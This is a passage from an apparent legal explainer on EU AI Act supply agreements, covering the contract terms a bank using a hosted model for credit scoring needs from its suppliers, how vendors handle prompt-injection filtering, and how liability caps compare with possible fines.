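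### What the supply agreement must cover

To get the bank the information it lacks, Article 25 requires the bank and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for its system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply fully with the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* bases this requirement on the suppliers' important role in the chain leading to the high-risk system.

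*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, interpreted the original rule as covering models. The Omnibus made this explicit by adding "AI model" to the text. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of open general-purpose models are not. A supplier covered by this rule cannot escape it by stating that customers must not build high-risk systems, unlike a company whose customer has repurposed its finished assistant. The supplier could still refuse to sell to the bank.

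For the scoring system, the agreement should cover at least:

- the exact model version, and how much notice the bank gets before it changes or disappears
- known weaknesses and the results of the developer's attack tests
- permission to attack the hosted model in tests, so that abuse monitoring does not lead to a suspension of the bank's account
- the filter's error rates on an agreed set of documents, and what happens to a request when the filter is down
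- a deadline for telling the bank about security flaws and incidents
- the origin of the training data, and any finding that the developer used them unlawfully
- help with answering an authority's questions.

Amazon makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection, Microsoft's page on Prompt Shields gives no error rates, and Google's platform sends prompts to Gemini unchecked if Model Armor is unavailable. These published positions don't conflict with Article 15, because the duty in that article falls on the bank. But a bank that accepted them without getting further commitments from the provider would have little evidence to give an authority about the parts of the system it does not control.

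A small bank may find it hard to negotiate, because a large cloud company has little reason to change its standard contract for one customer. The AI Office may publish model terms for such agreements, but their use would be voluntary. The Omnibus adds some pressure by allowing fines for breaching the duty to reach an agreement. However, the new provision refers to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies a component. A model developer is itself a provider, but a cloud company that only hosts another company's model may be neither a provider nor an operator. If so, the bank could be fined for lacking an agreement that the cloud company refused to sign, and the cloud company could not be fined.

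The agreement also needs to deal with money. Cloud contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to an amount based on the fees paid. Suppose the bank pays €400,000 a year for the hosted model, has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, and has accepted a limit of one year's fees. For a breach of a provider's duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher:

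maximum fine = 3% × €2,000,000,000 = €60,000,000

share covered by the liability limit = €400,000 / €60,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A fine of that size is unlikely for a single weakness, and national law may prevent the bank from passing a fine on to its supplier. Compensation for applicants and the cost of rechecking thousands of loans could also exceed €400,000. The bank should therefore ask for a higher limit for failures of the promised security measures. If the supplier refuses, the bank has to account for the remaining risk when deciding whether to use a hosted model for credit scoring, or reduce the model's part in the score.
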